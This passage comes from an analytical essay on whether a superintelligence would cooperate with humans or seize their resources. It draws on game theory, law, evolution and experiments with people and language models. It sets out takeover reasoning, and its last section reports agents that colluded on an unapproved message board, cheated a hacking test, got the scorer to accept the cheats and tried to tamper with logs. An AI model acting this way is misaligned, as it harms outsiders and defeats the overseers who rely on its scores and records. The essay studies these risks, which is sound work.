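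On this scale, a strong agent can have a reason to help a weak one that can do nothing in return. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players. Each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player, and nobody knows their place in the line. A player who gives can expect that the similar player before them also gave, and so comes out ahead. He then imagines an advanced civilisation that finds a primitive one and considers destroying it for its resources. If the advanced civilisation spares it, it has reason to expect that stronger civilisations that reason the same way will also spare weaker ones. This version of the argument is the most promising for humans, because it doesn't require them to have anything to offer.

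But this argument works only while the strong are unsure how strong they are. If the players know their positions, the first has nobody before them and keeps the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on. A superintelligence confident that nothing stronger existed would be like the first player. It would still spare the weak if it followed whatever policy it would have chosen before learning its position. Oesterheld recommends this, but many other decision theories don't require it.

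Superrational cooperators also have no reason to help everybody. Oesterheld argues that they can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally, since that rule would never exclude a superrational agent. Young children and animals don't reason this way, and philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem suggest that most philosophers don't either. Those who are excluded might still benefit indirectly, because a machine that helps superrational humans has to promote what those humans value, which may include the welfare of everyone else. How much this protects the excluded depends on how many superrational humans there are, what those humans care about and how much weight the machine gives to their values.

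Oesterheld doesn't claim that superrational agents are moral. He describes a group of sadists playing a similar game in which the prize is hours to spend torturing a slave. By cooperating, they all get more hours. He also compares an agent that adopts other agents' goals for superrational reasons to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. Her conduct may be impeccable, but it depends on her circumstances. Similarly, a machine that treated humans well only for superrational reasons would stop doing so if it came to believe that its choice was no longer evidence of what others would choose.

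## Trade, law and knowledge: what humans could offer a superintelligence

A superintelligence that rejects Hofstadter's reasoning may still have ordinary reasons to keep humans alive. It might profit from their work or want to study them. It might also depend on property law in its dealings with other machines, and robbing humans could weaken that law. These reasons are all self-interested, so the machine would weigh them against what it could do with humans' land, energy and matter.

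### Comparative advantage

A machine that is better than humans at everything could still gain from trading with them. Economists have known this principle, called comparative advantage, since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, when they differ in how much of one good they must give up to produce another.

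Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or do 1,000 repairs, while a human can make 1 part or do 4 repairs.

| | Parts per hour | Repairs per hour | Parts given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |

The AI is 1,000 times better than the human at making parts but only 250 times better at repairs. If it buys 4 repairs from the human for 2 parts, it saves enough time to make 4 parts, so it ends up 2 parts ahead. The repairs take the human an hour, in which they could have made 1 part, so they end up 1 part ahead. Both sides would gain at any price between 1 and 4 parts for the 4 repairs.

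The AI still gains from the trade as it improves. If it becomes ten times faster at both tasks, each repair it does still means making 1 fewer part, and the trade still brings it 2 parts an hour. But those 2 parts become a smaller share of its output. At the original speed it makes 2 parts in 7.2 seconds, so the trade is worthwhile only if finding, instructing and checking the human takes less than 7.2 seconds of its working time each hour. At ten times the speed, the limit is 0.72 seconds.

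### When taking pays better than trading

The example compares trading with the human only to ignoring the human, but a much stronger party could also turn the human into something more efficient. Readers raised this option in a 2010 LessWrong thread about Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea". One participant had argued that an AI that got rid of humans would give up a mutually profitable game of potentially infinite length for a short-term gain. Others answered that comparative advantage only makes trading with an inefficient partner better than leaving that partner idle, and that if the AI can easily convert the partner, it does better to do that than to trade.

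Suppose the human's land and energy could run a machine that makes 10 parts an hour. The AI gets 2 parts an hour from trade and 10 from seizure, so seizure is better unless it uses up more than 8 parts an hour. A LessWrong post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, gives a similar condition: those with the power to take humans' property would seem to do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the humans might produce with it. A selfish AI would seize property even more readily, because it would count only the 2 parts an hour it receives from trade, not the total gain of 3.

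Seizing land brings a lasting gain, because much of the loss comes once, in the fighting, while the land goes on producing. With an hourly discount factor of 0.999, an extra 8 parts every hour is worth 8/(1 − 0.999), or 8,000 parts, so the AI would accept a fight in which it lost anything less than that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be 800. Patience favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a player who cheats gains once and then loses in every later round. Seizing land puts the loss first and the gains later, so patience makes the AI more dangerous.

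### Ants, horses and sunlight

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they get the reason wrong, because ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and that for about $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

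People can't hire ants because they have no way to tell ants what they want done or that they will pay for it, whereas an AI could tell humans both. Grace adds that humans wouldn't need to share all the AI's concepts, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful message to an ant. She concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. But AIs might become very powerful well before then, and humans could still be useful for many niche tasks in the meantime.

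Grace is right that power alone doesn't make trade pointless. But the calculation about seizure still holds, because it doesn't depend on humans being useless or unable to communicate. An ant colony that understood English could avoid dying under a new building, but it would still have to leave the site. Humans who accepted a similar offer from a superintelligence would lose their land, and the superintelligence would be spared the effort of killing them.

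Land and energy are central to Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which responds to people who expected superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth, giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it could collect. That is the same fraction as $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare Earth the sunlight just because it easily could, as Arnault wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77.

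You also couldn't count on getting the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to offer the machine more for their sunlight than it could produce by using that sunlight itself. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the cost of its hay. It also didn't make peaceful trade the most profitable choice for Europeans in the Americas, since the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than their land. The second example is especially relevant because the two groups could talk to each other and did trade, in furs among other things.

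The argument also depends on some machine always wanting more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one, because a company whose AI went to live in the woods with one solar panel would call it a failure and build another. An unambitious AI might also create an ambitious one to do its work. This makes it unlikely that *every* superintelligence would be content with little energy, which is enough for his argument because a single exception could take the sunlight.

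Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take around 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A machine that cared even slightly about humans for their own sake might give up that much energy, but one that didn't care would treat it as a small loss with nothing in return.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to make trade worth more than conflict. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law such an AI is somebody's property. Its owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and it will want to prevent this. They represent the result as a prisoner's dilemma, with the humans' payoff first:

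| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Courts can enforce small bargains, such as some computing power in exchange for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a peace treaty, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earn, and the right to sue people who deliberately damage them. In the model, each completed bargain earns each side 3 points, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each has earned 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

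This result leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of bargains required, but no number is enough if the discount factor δ is too low. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000. This may not be a serious problem if bargains are frequent. With one a day, the two sides would need only modest patience, valuing a point next year at about 80% of a point now.

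Two other difficulties are more serious. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade would bring each side 6,000 points, a side does better by trading only if it puts the chance of an attack below 50%. At 5,001 points, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. Trade therefore has to be very profitable, or trust very high, before either side can safely choose not to attack.

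In the model, victory also brings a one-time gain, while trade brings in points every round indefinitely. But a victorious AI would own farms, mines and power stations that keep producing. If they brought it at least 3 points a round on top of the 5,000, trade would never catch up. Whether they would depends on how few resources the AI would need to replace human labour, which is again a question of comparative advantage.

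Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at everything, including maintaining its own computers. If it is short of computer chips, steering a repair robot takes computing time away from finding primes, so it would do better to hire humans, who don't need chips to live, and pay them in something it has plenty of. If it is short of energy, human workers use up what it lacks, and it would have a strong reason to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

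They think trade of the first kind could last no matter how intelligent the AI became. But a superintelligence can use energy and materials to make more chips, so a shortage of chips alone seems unlikely to last. In the long run, the limits would be energy and matter, which humans also need.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade encourages peace between humans. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is good evidence about groups with similar abilities, but none of these groups could have replaced the other with machines. It is therefore weak evidence about how a superintelligence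 would behave if it could replace humans.

Their own proposals reflect this limit. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private, because any of these could suddenly change the payoffs. They also mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources after an AI takeover. In the earlier example, trade would become the better choice if this system cut the output of the seized land from 10 parts an hour to less than 2. But the system could also ruin the humans' own land by mistake.

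### Robin Hanson's argument from property law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could be safe even when their labour is worth nothing. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need low prices and law-abiding neighbours, but they don't need those neighbours to want their skills or share their values. He thought humans could likewise live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

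This partly answers the example of the horses. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson grants that most horses could not earn a subsistence wage. But unlike horses, which owned nothing, humans who own land and shares can live on the income. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size and humans owned only 0.1% of it, they would still have ten times as much as the whole world has now.

Hanson's argument also applies to the calculation about seizure. On his account, the law protects humans even if they produce nothing, because it makes robbing them less worthwhile. If an AI that broke the law would lose more than 8 parts an hour from lost dealings with other AIs, it should leave the human's land alone.

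Hanson developed the idea in a reply to Chalmers, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), where he argued that conflicts between more and less capable minds are common between generations. In the conclusion, which he quoted on his blog in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could then save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Their descendants would hesitate to break these contracts because the larger social order would by then depend on contract law. He thought this far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs, and every system they create, will always have benign values.

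The LessWrong post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* answers that shared values would in principle be much better than trade. A world economy devoted to pleasing you would do more for you than one that only sold you things. Hanson could accept this and still prefer law as the more achievable aim.

The comparison with generations is less convincing. Retirees were once as capable as the workers who now support them, and the workers expect to retire in their turn, so both groups have a reason to keep the system going. An AI would lack this reason because it will never become a human. AI could also improve much faster than human generations have. In reply to a related claim of Hanson's, Chalmers pointed out that average IQ scores rise by about 3 points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. He was discussing machines as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans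 are beyond mice, and he thought they could arrive within centuries. Contract law has never operated with a gap that large between one generation and the next.

### Whether AIs could agree to rob humans

AIs might need property law among themselves and still leave humans out of it, as in Goertzel's two-class society, where equals treat each other ethically and exploit everyone else. Hanson's readers raised the same worry, and he replied the next day in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He wrote that everybody else could rob and kill today's retirees, but they don't. Organising it would be difficult, and doing it once would make it easier to do again, so each of them would have to fear being in the next group. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them and resist the plan. Hanson therefore wanted machines to live, work and trade with humans as closely as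 possible.

A rough calculation shows how far fear of being next could protect humans. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and *N* equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs divide the humans' property among themselves at no cost, each AI's share rises from (1 − *h*)/*N* to 1/*N*. But suppose the precedent adds a probability *r* that an AI will later lose everything in the same way. Robbing the humans then pays only when

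(1 − *r*)/*N* > (1 − *h*)/*N*, that is, when *r* < *h*.

If humans own 1% of all wealth, an AI should refuse to help seize it when it thinks the precedent would add more than one percentage point to its own risk of ruin. Humans would be safer the less they owned, because there would be less to gain from robbing them.

The result depends on why an AI would expect to be robbed next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that a sharp boundary between two groups is dangerous because people who rob a clearly separate minority can expect the robbery to stop there, and each can expect the rest of the majority to join in. The boundary between humans and machines is about as sharp as any could be. An AI that was sure other AIs would stop at that boundary would put *r* at zero, and would then gain from robbing humans however little they owned. The post recommends a wide range of robots and mixtures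 of robots and humans, so that nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies. It also warns against separate laws for humans and machines.

According to the same post, conspirators have to recruit a majority, weighted by power, before anyone reports them, and anybody they approach risks punishment for keeping quiet. This obstacle would be smaller for machines that can read each other's code, because a conspirator could check whom to trust before revealing the plan. It would also be smaller if a few machines held most of the power. A single machine stronger than everyone else combined would not need to conspire.

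Hanson's example of retirees also has a weakness. Most people feel compassion for the old, so it is unclear how much of their safety is due to the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking at groups that many people would be glad to rob, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities. The post's tentative view is that such groups lose a good deal, sometimes through laws that only appear fair, but still do much better than they would without any law. If that is right, the law offers some protection even without compassion. Humans would still have little reason to relax, since that protection has often failed groups the majority did not care about.

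Machines could also ruin humans without breaking any law. A reader of Hanson's post on Chalmers imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They might pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive and charge later generations the market price. The AIs would outvote ten billion humans 10,000 to 1, and the humans could not appeal to property rights, because nobody owns the air. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out human savings.

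Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse danger, that humans would tax away what AIs earn. They point out that few governments tax foreign companies and non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though many elections exclude both groups. Such taxes would destroy the gains from trading with them. That gives humans a reason to treat productive AIs fairly, but it wouldn't stop AIs from taxing humans who lived on savings and had no work to offer.

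### Humans as a source of knowledge

A machine that had no use for human labour might still want information. Forum commenters have suggested that almost any superintelligence would preserve some humans for the historical record, or leave life on Earth running as a museum piece. This fits Omohundro's account of the basic AI drives, since knowledge helps with nearly any goal. Earth is also the only place where intelligent life is known to have evolved, so a machine that wanted to predict what other civilisations might be like would have one example to study. It could not undo destroying that example, so it would have a reason to wait if it was unsure what it might later need to know.

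But it could satisfy this interest with very few people. A random sample of 10,000, roughly one person in 800,000, is enough to estimate the share of humanity with a particular trait to within about one percentage point. Halving the error would take four times as many people, so each additional person adds less than the one before. A random sample would miss some languages and rare conditions, but the machine could choose people for variety and still keep only a tiny fraction of the population.

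A superintelligence that wanted to learn from humans might not need living ones. It could store books, films and genomes, and simulate people when a question couldn't be answered from the records, if this took less energy than keeping the human race alive. Unlike an archive, a living civilisation keeps producing new history. But a superintelligence would keep billions of people alive for this reason only if it expected to learn more from them than from other uses of the same resources, such as telescopes or experiments.

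Even the few who survived might not be treated well. A machine that wanted an accurate record of human history would have no reason to prevent the next famine, and might learn more by watching it. Biologists keep millions of mice to learn from them, but those mice live in cages and most die in the laboratory.

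## Whether greater intelligence brings more cooperation: evolution, people and language models

Besides these particular reasons for sparing humans, some optimists appealed to a general pattern, as Waser did in citing evolution and history. If more intelligent creatures have usually cooperated more, we might expect a superintelligence to continue the trend. This argument is partly factual, and evidence about it comes from evolution, experiments on people and AI systems.

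### Pernar's argument from natural selection

In *Benevolence*, Stefan Pernar tried to derive a definition of goodness from natural selection. He argued that nothing about food is good in itself, but people enjoy overeating because those of our ancestors who didn't enjoy it were less likely to survive a winter after a poor harvest. He thought moral beliefs work the same way. His slogan, "Good is what is left", meant that people can believe almost anything, and the beliefs they now call good are the ones that have not yet died out.

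He combined this with Valentin Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions, in which separate parts such as molecules, cells or individuals join into a larger whole, and a new system controls how they interact. The whole can pursue its own goals and is more intelligent and flexible than its parts were. Turchin's theory covers the origins of life, many-celled organisms and symbolic thought. This history can look like a trend of competing parts becoming cooperating wholes, with humans and machines joining next. Pernar expected human minds to merge with a superintelligence eventually.

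But if good means whatever survives, a superintelligence that replaced humanity would be good by definition. Pernar acknowledged this. He wrote that humans are not necessarily fitter than cockroaches, because in a nuclear war a high tolerance for radiation might be more useful than thumbs and a large brain. He also warned that an AI told to "do good" might take this to mean "increase fitness" and turn all the matter and energy it could reach into computing hardware. An AI told to do good towards humanity might do the same to the solar system to protect humanity from alien AIs.

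He therefore wanted designers to choose the AI's top-level goal carefully. He first proposed that the AI treat every human as if they were already maximally fit. It would build each person an environment with no selection pressures, where they would live in permanent bliss but could never grow. Because being unable to grow would make people suffer, he revised the goal. The AI should minimise involuntary suffering, direct any unavoidable suffering towards growth, and give people who suffer voluntarily in order to grow at least as much joy as they suffered.

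In this plan, benevolence comes from the designers rather than from selection, and the AI's first task would be to shield humans from selection. In later online discussions, Pernar made the stronger claim that compassion is necessary for long-term survival and that a sufficiently rational AI would reinterpret any goal that conflicted with compassion. That claim depends on whether selection would act on a superintelligence and would favour compassion towards humans.

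### What selection needs

Natural selection requires many competitors that differ in the traits they pass on to successors, and those traits must affect how many successors they leave. Selection usually favours cooperation between unrelated competitors only if they also meet repeatedly, as the programs did in Axelrod's simulated populations, or know one another's reputations.

A single dominant AI would escape these conditions. It would have no competitors to displace it, and if it copied itself, it could check each copy against the original, leaving very little variation for selection to act on. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation gives it a reason to do this. Pernar wrote that an entity that didn't pursue fitness would eventually give way to one that did, but this requires that another such entity exists or could arise. The possibility of distant aliens, which Pernar feared, would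 give the AI a reason to become strong but no obvious reason to be kind to the humans nearby.

If many AIs competed for a long time, selection could shape them, but it wouldn't necessarily favour the kind ones. Suppose two lines of machines start with equal resources and double them every year, but one line gives 1% of its resources to humans each year and gets nothing back. After 100 years the generous line will hold about 27% of the two lines' combined resources, and after 500 years less than 1%. It would grow faster than the other line if humans returned more than it gave them. Selection therefore favours treating humans well under the same condition as self-interest does, but it doesn't require the AIs to work out whether the condition holds.

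Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses this argument. *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter forum piece, accepts that selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that altruism evolves only under certain conditions, such as kinship or reciprocity. But it warns against assuming that AIs will share the vices that evolution gave humans, since an AI need not have evolved through natural selection.

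If selection doesn't shape a superintelligence, evolution gives us no reason to fear it or to expect it to cooperate, and its goals will depend on how people build it. If selection does shape it, the two conditions for altruism are not very promising for humans, because humans and machines are not kin, and reciprocity requires humans to be able to return favours that matter to the machine.

### Cells, bodies and societies

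The history of life contains some cases of close cooperation. The cells in a human body mostly live and die for the body's benefit, and because they carry nearly the same genes, a skin cell that dies for the body helps copies of its own genes survive. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They aren't closely related to the cells around them, but mitochondria and cells now need each other to reproduce. A superintelligence would depend on humans in this way only if it couldn't maintain and copy itself, or if its designers had somehow made it dependent.

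A larger whole also doesn't always treat its parts well. The body destroys billions of its own cells every day, including infected cells and cells it no longer needs. If humans became parts of a larger system controlled by a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have a reason to maintain them as long as they were useful to the system, much as the body maintains its cells. Most people hope for more than this from a benevolent superintelligence.

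Cooperation within a group can also make the group more dangerous to everyone else. A lion's cells cooperate extremely well, which makes the lion better at killing zebras. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another and to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. If he was right, selection favoured loyalty and sympathy within tribes partly because these traits helped tribes win wars. The evolutionary record is good evidence that cooperation can develop without a designer and on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that cooperators will cooperate with those they don't need.

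### Experiments with people

Experiments allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare people of different ability in the same game. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at many universities. According to *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017), an economics blog post, he used 36 studies of American college students from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American entrance exam. Econlib, an economics website, quotes an earlier abstract in which students at the best universities cooperated about 15% more often than typical students.

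Jones's explanation comes from Axelrod, who advised people to encourage cooperation by making players more patient and perceptive. In an article in Evonomics, Jones argues that people with higher IQs tend to be both. They more readily understand what game they are playing, and they focus more on the long-term rewards of cooperating. This is plausible, but it only explains why clever people would cooperate when they benefit from it, and a perceptive player would also be quicker to notice when cooperating is against their interests.

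Jones's data are limited evidence even about people, because he compared universities, not individual players, and universities with high scores may differ from others in wealth or in how well their students know each other. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a LessWrong post about the study, objects that the sample covers only humans, and a narrow range of them, so it has no implications for Friendly AI. That may be slightly too strong, since patience and foresight could matter for any agent that plays repeated games, but nobody can confidently extend a trend in exam scores to a superintelligence.

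Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel avoided the problem with university averages by testing the players themselves with Raven's matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. A pair's average score helped predict whether both players would cooperate. Higher scorers were also more likely to respond to a partner's cooperation by cooperating in the second round.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers sorted people into groups by intelligence. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos compared groups that were otherwise similar. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the higher-intelligence groups and declined in the lower-intelligence groups. This suggests that the more intelligent participants learned from experience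 that cooperation was profitable, rather than starting with a kinder attitude.

The players' strategies differed greatly too. *Cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post, quotes estimates from an early version of the research:

| Strategy | Lower-scoring players | Higher-scoring players |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Above 50% | About 0% |
| GRIM or TIT FOR TAT | About 45% | About 67% |

The researchers also ran a version in which the game was less likely to continue after each round, which works like a lower discount factor. The more intelligent groups cooperated no more than the others in this version. *Cooperative smarts* reports that the lower-scoring players were, if anything, slightly more cooperative when cooperation was less profitable in the long run.

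Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos also sorted people by conscientiousness and agreeableness in a longer study, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They again found that intelligence greatly increases cooperation in the long run. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a gain now against losses later.

These results support part of the optimists' case. Intelligent people do seem better at recognising when cooperation will benefit them and at keeping it going. But the more intelligent groups lost their advantage when the incentives became weaker, so their cooperation depended on what they had to gain. The experiments also gave both players the same moves and payoffs, and neither player could take the other's money and end the game.

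### When players know who is smarter

People may also behave differently when they know that a partner is less able than they are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about their own and their partner's cognitive ability. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted and cooperated with their partners less when they knew those partners had lower ability.

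The team also used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. When the difference between the two players' payoffs was small, information about ability made coordination harder, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

A purely selfish player could reasonably distrust a less able partner. In the earlier calculation about reciprocators and defectors, with a discount factor of 0.6, TIT FOR TAT earns more than always defecting only if the partner has a more than 50% chance of reciprocating. By the strategy estimates above, that chance is about 45% for lower scorers and 67% for higher scorers, so the player should cooperate with higher scorers and defect against lower ones. The real experiments had different payoffs, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the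 player should cooperate with both. But the example shows that players who have nothing against less able partners could still treat them worse.

This is probably the most relevant human evidence, because it concerns dealings between unequal partners who know that they are unequal. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would distrust people in the same way. A superintelligence could predict a particular person's behavior much better than a test score can, so a reliable person might have less trouble convincing it that they would cooperate. The superintelligence would still need a reason to want that cooperation, and the experiments can't show whether it would have one, because their rules made each player's payoff depend on the other player.

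### Language models that reason before they answer

Language models offer another kind of test, because developers have released similar models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes them better at difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics. If better reasoning leads to cooperation, they should cooperate more than similar models without this training.

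In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models from four companies in six economic games, with 100 trials per model in each game. In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points overall, while each of the others gains 50. Each player ends up with 200 points if everybody contributes and 100 if nobody does.

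The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated in a single round:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

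The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but by widely varying amounts. The Gemini model almost stopped cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. So the developer seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons first.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason more. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps. Telling it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced its cooperation by 57.7%.

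Standard game theory recommends defecting in a single-round game, so the reasoning models may just have found the textbook answer. The repeated game is a better test of the optimists' argument. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every combination, for ten rounds. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, which ruled out backward induction. Groups containing only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups containing only GPT-4o.

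In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Groups with more o1 players earned less. Since o1 itself earned little when it played against copies of itself, its behaviour was not a good strategy even for a selfish player. A superintelligence would probably notice this, so the result is poor evidence that it would refuse to cooperate with its equals.

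GPT-4o's generosity doesn't show that intelligence leads to cooperation either. Li and Shirado suggest that it may come from training in which people reward helpful and considerate answers. If so, these models cooperate because developers taught them to, and reasoning may weaken what they learned.

### Rewards, punishment and exploitation

Waser expected communities to keep their members cooperating by punishing those who don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do this. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed its members to reward and punish each other. A member of that group could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6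 and split the total equally among its members, so if all seven agents joined the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. They compared the models with people in an earlier experiment:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
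| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| Humans | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. Explaining one of its choices, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But across the three versions of o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, which complicates the conclusion that reasoning makes models selfish. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers could afford just one run of the high-reasoning version, which also had the most free riders of the three.

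People in the earlier experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model gave more punishments than rewards, and Llama gave about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards. Llama's high contributions show that a group of machines can cooperate without much punishment, at least when all of them behave alike. But Waser's argument concerns an agent that would behave badly unless others stopped it, and a group that rarely punishes might not deter such an agent.

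Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, similar to Axelrod's. The entrants were models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and well-known strategies such as TIT FOR TAT and GRIM. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them against hostile opponents.

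Payne and Alloui-Cros also analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that the models gave for their moves. The models considered how long the game might last and the opponent's likely strategy, and this reasoning affected their decisions. So two families of models both reasoned about the future but behaved very differently towards a cooperative partner. Jones's explanation for human cooperation, that patient and perceptive players see the benefits, doesn't account for this difference, because a player can use the same foresight to find out whom it can safely exploit.

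The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the much more capable models released since then may behave differently. Even a clear trend in these results wouldn't justify a prediction about superintelligence. The games also gave each player the same powers. A model could refuse to contribute or defect against its partner, but it couldn't replace the other players and keep their future earnings. The results still count against the idea that cooperation automatically increases as AI systems get better at reasoning.

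### Agents that cooperated against an outsider

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together for several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate environment meant to isolate it. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper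 with its logs. Their skill at cooperating with one another made them more dangerous to Hugging Face, which was not part of their group. The incident is a real example of the pattern that Goertzel feared, in which agents cooperate among themselves at an outsider's expense, though it can't show how a superintelligence would treat humans. A LessWrong thread about the report describes one agent that decided not to take part after working out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face.

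## Fox and Shulman's reply: cooperation lasts while the weaker party matters

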